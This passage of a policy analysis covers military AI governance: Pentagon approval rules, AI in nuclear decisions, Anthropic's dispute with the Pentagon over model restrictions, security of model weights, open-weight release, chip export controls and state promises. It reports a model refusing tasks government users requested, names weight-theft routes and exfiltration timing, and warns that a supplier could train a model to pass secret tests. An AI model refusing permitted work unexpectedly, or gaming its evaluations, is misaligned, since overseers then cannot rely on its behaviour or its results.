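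Observers disagree about where policy is heading. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it and an executive order from the same week as signs that the administration has become more cautious since it took office in 2025. Both readings may be right, since a government can want tighter security around AI models and still want its forces to use them sooner. The instruction to remove barriers is more relevant to autonomous weapons.

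The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Each armed service will create a component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

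MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command is about a year away and that a preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will bring operators and entrepreneurs together and move "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units. The command would have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it would buy and develop equipment as well as use it. US Special Operations Command already does this, and the directive's working group advises it, among other organisations, on whether a weapon needs senior approval.

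The announcement does not give the new command the power to approve its own autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, that decision would stay with officials outside the command. But the command would probably be the first to judge whether a weapon needed their approval, and it would have an incentive to decide that it didn't. An updated directive could also give the command more say in approvals. Putting users and engineers together should help them find faults sooner, which is an advantage as long as someone else still decides whether the faults are serious enough to keep a weapon out of service.

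### Rules for AI and nuclear decisions

Congress has passed one general provision on this subject, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Its first half is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, which welcomes AI in early warning, planning and secure communications, and calls for care. The second half states that it is US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human actions.

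A president cannot repeal section 1638, but it binds a president less than it may seem to. It contains no ban, penalty or duty to report, and it does not specify who decides whether a particular AI system compromises a safeguard. Its clause on human action also applies too late to help a president already misled by a false AI assessment.

Executive policy briefly covered that earlier stage. The framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, banned certain uses of AI by national security agencies. Agencies could not remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to estimate the civilian toll of a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.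 The word "informing" made the nuclear ban broader than section 1638, since a warning centre informs a president's decision but does not execute it.

NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as a burden on the adoption of AI. The bans have therefore lost the memorandum's authority, though some may survive in Pentagon policy. Three days after NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to put several restrictions into law, including a ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear use. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes these restrictions as already part of Pentagon policy, but a defence secretary can withdraw such a policy as easily as a president can withdraw a memorandum.

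The proposed successor to section 1638 is stronger. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would categorically forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill that month.

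If Congress passed the committee's text, no president could lawfully build an American version of Perimeter that launched without people, and a later president could not undo the ban by memorandum. The ban is worth having, but it would not apply to a president who simply accepted an AI system's recommendation. A ban on AI in targeting would remove one source of bad recommendations, but it would also rule out harmless uses such as checking a plan for errors.

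### Senator Kelly's two bills

Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026. The first, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, would write key principles of Directive 3000.09 into law and extend them from autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's other AI capabilities. His office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* defines "ultimate human responsibility" as ensuring that commanders and operators can understand, supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force.

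The bill would also create a central database of failures, near misses and attacks that did not match the commander's intent. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots and airlines report small incidents so that engineers can correct a fault before it causes a crash. The database may be the most useful part of the bill, because reviewers could use it to compare what designers promised about a system with what it had done in service.

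Kelly's second bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act, has a Republican co-sponsor, Tom Cotton. It would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of its personnel and identify the jobs that people must still be able to do without it. The results could help show whether a warning centre could safely switch off a faulty AI system. The bill would not restrict any AI system.

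Neither bill is law. The Armed Services Committee took most of its text on military AI from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added large parts of Kelly's first bill. The combined text would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to keep records of how they select targets. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole defence act to the Senate. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran.

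O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This probably overstates what the provision would do. In its text, the committee still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text would require that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each attack. Arms control experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft about two of the June bills warned that exceptions could make the bills ineffective. Gillibrand's bill, for example, would exempt systems used for "defensive" purposes, a word that armed forces can apply broadly.

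The text has since stalled for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House passed its defence act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final version. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, one of the provisions' main sponsors, as next in line to lead the Armed Services Committee from January 2027. He will be well placed to revive the provisions if they fail this year.

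### The supplier as a second gatekeeper

A company that sells AI to a government may have its own approval rules. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access to the models for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

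Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Such a designation keeps a company's products out of defence systems and contractors' work for the department. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

The Pentagon argued that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse a task or shut down during an operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, added that no private company should "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

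Courts have ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear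 that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce contract terms by training them into the model. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not fit an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

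Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader bans that Lin blocked are not in force.

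The dispute resembles the conflict between positive and negative control, except that Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to properly authorised orders. A supplier's restriction can enforce such limits, whereas code locks cannot and most other safeguards do not.

A supplier's restrictions fill a gap in the law only while the government keeps buying from that supplier. The Pentagon can turn to a company that accepts "all lawful uses", or build its own model. Voters cannot remove a company's managers, who may also drop a restriction when a large contract depends on it. The Pentagon's worry about surprise refusals is also reasonable, whatever its motives in this case. Commanders can plan around a limit they know about and have tested, but an unexpected refusal could be as dangerous as any other malfunction. If a legislature wants the limits Anthropic asked for, it would do better to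 write them into law, where they would apply to every supplier.

### Britain and France

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. This binds Britain and France but not the United States, which never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. But Britain and France both declared on joining that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons, so on their reading Article 36 does not require a review of AI in a nuclear system. The review is also about whether a weapon is lawful, which is a different question from how often it will fail.

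Beyond that duty, Britain relies mostly on policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also commits Britain to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. A ministry rulebook from 2024, Joint Service Publication 936, requires each main defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of its projects. The rulebook covers AI across defence, including software that only advises, so it applies to many systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Ministers can change either document without a vote in Parliament.

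Which weapons a state rejects as autonomous depends on how it defines autonomy. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, recommended that France reject fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by military commanders. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, which can carry out some attacks by themselves within limits that commanders have set, subject to conditions on training, testing and control.

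France would probably class the American drone that hunts missile launchers as partly autonomous if its commander set the area and type of target in advance. France could then approve it despite rejecting "fully autonomous" weapons. The United States has no such ban but would put the drone through two senior reviews. A state's position on autonomous weapons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weapons it counts as autonomous.

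### Approval under pressure

Secrecy makes all of these systems hard to judge from outside. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so some legislators should know more than the public. But the officials who approve a weapon also write the report, and few legislators have the staff to check technical claims about a classified system.

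War weakens the rules when they matter most, because a country at war can nearly always claim an "urgent military need". The United States has been fighting Iran during much of the period in which it has adopted military AI tools fastest. Some waivers will be justified, since delay can also lead to deaths. A waiver that expired after 90 days unless the deputy secretary renewed it would at least stop an emergency exception from becoming permanent. Waiving tests would be riskier for anything connected to nuclear forces, where a single failure could do far more harm than the delay.

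Requiring several signatures may also provide less protection than it seems to. The two under secretaries who sign at each stage both answer to the defence secretary, as does the deputy secretary who can waive their review. If the secretary has made rapid adoption a priority, all of them will feel the same pressure. They are also likely to read the same test results, so a flaw in those results could mislead them all.

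Independent testing would help more than requiring a fourth official's approval. The Senate committee would give this role to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which reports separately from the people who develop weapons. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The law would also work only if the executive obeyed it. The administration has refused to follow some recent defence statutes or denied that Congress had the power to pass them. If it did the same with this law, Congress would have to respond by cutting funds, holding hearings or, in the extreme, impeaching officials.

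Even an honest and independent review can approve a system that later causes a disaster, as possibly happened with the strike on the school in Minab. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite, argues that the Maven targeting system relied on outdated information, since the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, people had failed to update a database, but nobody used Maven without permission and the software stayed within its authorised scope. A review before Maven entered service might have found nothing wrong with it.

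Approval also goes out of date, because reviewers judge one version of a system for the uses they expect, but a supplier may replace an AI model several times a year and troops find new uses for it. Schiff's bill would require a fresh review after any significant modification. Someone would have to decide what counts as significant, and senior officials could not study every update. A workable compromise might be to repeat a fixed set of crisis tests after each update and require new signatures whenever the results changed by more than an agreed amount. The testers would have to keep those tests secret from the supplier, or its engineers might train the model to pass them.

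## Keeping dangerous AI capability out of unauthorised hands

Approval rules do not stop a terrorist group, a hostile state or an employee who plans to sell a model, because none of them will ask for approval. The remaining safeguard is to deny them the tools they need, which for AI are the trained model and the chips that run it. A group that wanted a biological weapon would also need laboratory materials. Denying access does not restrain a lawful government that uses its own AI recklessly, or keep an AI agent within its authorised scope.

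### Why nuclear material is easier to guard

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few facilities can make either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Operators measure and record their stocks, so a stolen bomb core leaves a gap in an inventory. Measurement is less precise for powders and liquids. A plant that processed 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% might not notice the loss of 8. But the thief would have material for only one bomb, and the police could search for and recover it.

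A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing. The thief can also make any number of further copies, so seizing one does not undo the theft. The owner therefore has to catch the copying as it happens.

In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from groups and individuals, whom the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind. The resolution requires every state to outlaw such weapons for "non-State actors", protect and account for related materials, and control exports. It defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in these activities, so the term covers a rogue officer as well as a terrorist.

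The resolution also covers technology on national control lists, so a government could list AI models that help people design such weapons. But the committee that oversees the resolution has no inspectors and depends largely on states' own reports, and requiring inventories would achieve little because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them.

### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief who has them doesn't need the huge amounts of data and computing power used to train a leading model. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words, and the thief would face no restrictions or monitoring.

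The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The team then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. The first four are:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
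| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |

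The hardware limit in SL4 slows theft because the model file is so large. Copying a two-terabyte model out over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second would take less than six hours. At one megabyte a second, which is still enough to send hundreds of pages of text every second, it would take about 23 days. That gives the owner time to notice, provided somebody is watching and the thief cannot carry the model out on a disk.

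SL5 is meant to defend against a state's highest-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a detailed standard, aims for a system that could "plausibly thwart" them, a cautious goal for the top level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI companies do not publicly state which level they have reached, so outsiders cannot tell how far the companies are from SL5.

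Military use makes a model harder to protect. A ship or forward base that must run the model without an outside connection needs its own copy, which an enemy might capture. Keeping every copy in one guarded data centre would make unauthorised use easier to prevent, but units could lose access whenever an attack cut their communications. A reasonable compromise would be to give exposed units a smaller model whose capture would matter less.

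A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability without the weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers, a technique called distillation. American security agencies reported in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Training methods are even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

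### Screening customers

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse customers, watch how they use the model and close their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

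Criminals get around such screening by stealing the accounts of approved customers. Google's security researchers studied a service called Jet Night that sells access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one of its suppliers used a victim's credentials to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. The traffic would have seemed to the model's provider to come from a legitimate company. Stolen access is still less dangerous than stolen weights, because the victim can cancel it. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims did so.

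Screening can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of its work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### Open weights and how long denial lasts

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, so guarding any particular copy is pointless. Users can run the model on their own computers and remove its safety training, and the developer can't see what they do or withdraw the model. Casual users still can't afford the hardware to run the largest models, but a state or a well-funded group can.

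Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The gap between open and closed models may be wider for the capabilities that matter most. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make the general gap nearly eight months.

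A developer that keeps a dangerous model closed therefore gains four to eight months before anyone can download something similar. If hospitals and power companies need a year to prepare for the new capability, they will be exposed for at least four months. These figures are averages, and a particular capability could spread faster or slower. Theft of the model could also eliminate the delay.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers find more flaws in models they can inspect. Hugging Face's experience supports the claim about defenders. The argument is stronger for cyber defence, where a defender can fix a flaw in days, than for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop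 and distribute. Governments might therefore accept open release in general but ask developers to withhold a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

How much a model helps is hard to measure, because someone who gets a correct answer from it may still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled the process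 of making a virus.

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to narrow this down because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but it could not rule out that AI gave no benefit. Participants in both groups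 named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These results suggest that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into capable virologists. They do not settle whether models increase the risk from people who already have training, which is part of Brent and McKelvey's concern about biological weapons. Nor do they show what newer models can do. On Epoch's general index, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial. Anyone can therefore now download, for free, a model with roughly the general ability that the trial tested, and no company can screen who uses it.

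### Screening orders for DNA

The trial's participants did not have to obtain their own materials. Someone trying to make a virus from its genetic sequence would need DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If an order matches, an expert decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, and can refuse it.

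This safeguard works whether the buyer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, because it controls a physical product rather than model weights. Its main weakness is that a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Rules that require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that screen do not affect privately funded groups, so a legal duty on every supplier to screen would be more effective. Software that looks for known threats may also miss new designs, which AI tools could make easier to produce. Suppliers would then need to update their screening as the models improved, and the months before open models catch up with closed ones would be a good time to do it.

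### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and China is at least ten years behind in making the best ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

American export policy has changed direction several times. A rule issued at the end of the Biden administration required licences for chip exports to much of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's best.

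Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the US conditions for selling H200 chips to China, which included independent testing and a cap at half the number sold to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a further condition, that Chinese importers check that no banned organisation used the chips, even remotely. The policy therefore relied on Chinese companies to keep the chips from their own country's armed forces. Nvidia confirmed in November 2026 that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

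Guidance from BIS (2026), the American export control agency, confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company required a licence wherever the company was located, but Chinese companies could still rent chips located outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

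The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the same rule requires licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and formally ends the Biden-era rule. The new rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Officials will have to police that exemption closely, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run such businesses and train advanced AI models.

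### What denying chips buys and what it costs

Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A company that lost 30% of its computing power and could not replace it would need about 143 days for a training run that used to take 100. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and expected delays to the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Supporters of the controls can fairly claim that the controls delay Chinese AI development.

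The delay may be much shorter for military AI than for commercial AI. Chinese organisations have built several large computing clusters with smuggled chips. There are far too few of these chips to supply the whole industry, but a government could reserve them for its armed forces. A small group with stolen or open weights needs even fewer chips, since running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A Chinese officer who uses AI under orders is an authorised user. Chip controls therefore mainly limit what a rival state can build, and do little to prevent unauthorised use.

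Critics argue that denying a rival chips speeds up the growth of its own chip industry. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is reportedly training its next main model on Huawei chips. If that works, other Chinese developers will need less American hardware, and the United States will have less control over them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had already taken over the home market by August. Yet China's top laboratories have kept using Nvidia's chips for their most demanding training, and Huawei's planned chips are still slower than Nvidia's best.

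Relaxing the controls is also unlikely to reverse China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 chip after Washington had allowed them, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

The harm to cooperation is harder to measure and may be more serious. China's foreign ministry called the new measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The rule came out as Trump left for a summit with President Xi. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* reports that analysts expected the rule to overshadow the talks but still saw room for some progress on AI safety. In September the two governments had discussed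 a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working.

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help both countries when an AI system does something nobody ordered, which chip controls do not address. The United States can reasonably keep its best chips from a military rival, but a few months' lead would not be worth losing the means of explaining an accident. Washington could reduce that risk by keeping the channel out of any bargaining over chips, although Beijing would have to agree to do the same.

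## What states have promised each other about military AI

Governments have exchanged several promises about military AI, including the channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 for warning each other of AI incidents. None of these promises is a treaty. Breaking a treaty violates international law, but a joint statement by two presidents creates no legal obligation, and a later government can drop it without notice. UN General Assembly resolutions on arms are only recommendations, even when the Assembly uses the word "demands".

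Political promises still have some uses. Leaders can make them without years of negotiation or a vote in a legislature. Officials who oppose a dangerous project can cite them, and other governments can complain when a state ignores them. Both uses require wording clear enough for people to recognise a breach.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the widest promise any nuclear-armed state has made on the subject because it covers "informing" those decisions, so an AI warning that reached a president unchecked would probably break it. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical" and how much human involvement is enough.

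Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published those words, but neither promised anything about the information behind the decision. India stated a similar policy of its own in October 2026, without exchanging promises with China or Pakistan. Its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026).

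The UN General Assembly went further than Biden and Xi in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which it adopted on 1 December 2025. In it, member states demand human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any parts that use AI. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they are carrying them out. The resolution does not define control or oversight.

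The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's official record. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

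The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for NC3. This was a fair objection, since the only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, and software that filters out false alarms could make warning systems safer. But the resolution calls for human control over systems that include AI, not for keeping AI out of NC3. Britain and France had already promised something close to this, and the preamble quotes their promise.

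Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems and disclose information about them. Pakistan's objection about risks outside NC3 is the strongest of these because, for example, AI that helps a rival find mobile missile launchers could make nuclear war more likely without being part of anyone's NC3.

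The United States may no longer consider itself bound by the 2022 wording. The resolution attributes that wording to Britain and France alone, and in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum that had made it a rule for American agencies.

The table applies each promise to three kinds of conduct. The resolution is not binding, so a "yes" in its row means only that the conduct would go against what the Assembly asked for.

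| Promise | Does it rule out a machine that launches by itself? | Does it rule out an AI warning that nobody checks? | Does it rule out a leader who simply follows AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Probably | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Probably | No |
| India, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Governments have been more willing to renounce machines that launch weapons by themselves than to accept limits on AI in warning and planning.

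### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. He called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of what the presidents had agreed:

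- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, however small. If "involved" means approving each attack, the rule would forbid weapons that Pentagon policy allows, such as a drone that finds and attacks missile launchers without asking an operator. If a commander who chose the search area that morning counts as involved, the rule would change very little. The second rule applies only to major actions but seems to require human control throughout. The third might require only that someone give the first order.

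The official Chinese account contains none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own remark, and the remark does not mention military use. The same account states that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it does distinguish agreements from remarks.

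Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

No agreed text appears to be public. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

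Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. China's disarmament ambassador had said in June that weapons should remain under human control, so the idea would not have been difficult for Xi to accept. But only the American side has described the understanding, in interviews. Chinese commanders cannot follow a rule that Beijing has not issued, and American diplomats cannot quote it to China if they suspect a breach. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious time to publish a sentence that both accept.

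They had no such difficulty with other subjects. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin also held a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration. Ozimek reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) that the three governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of names. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In its four points, the leaders support reform of the United Nations, plan to produce more refined petroleum, object to international courts that "abuse their jurisdiction", and reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

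The declaration doesn't mention AI, so it adds nothing to the promises about human control. It also has no legal force, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The Korea Times notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations.

The dialogue could still be useful if it happens, because it would include Russia, which has made no comparable promise to the United States or China about AI. Russia also said in 2025 that nuclear-armed states should first discuss AI in NC3 among themselves, which these talks would allow. An obvious first step would be to ask Putin to repeat the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024.

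### What counts as a "major military action"

As is typical of diplomatic language, two governments can both accept Bessent's phrase and mean different things by it. They might disagree, for example, about how it applies to a cyber operation, a missile-defence shot or a response that leaders have authorised in advance.

Suppose one country's AI agent enters a rival's military network to copy files about air defences. Nobody dies and nothing breaks, so the operation is minor if "major" refers to damage. But the network may also carry messages to nuclear forces, and the rival may be unable to tell whether the agent is copying files or preparing to cut communications. If "major" refers to possible consequences, the operation could be among the most serious the country carries out that year. That country might not realise this, because it may not know what else the network does.

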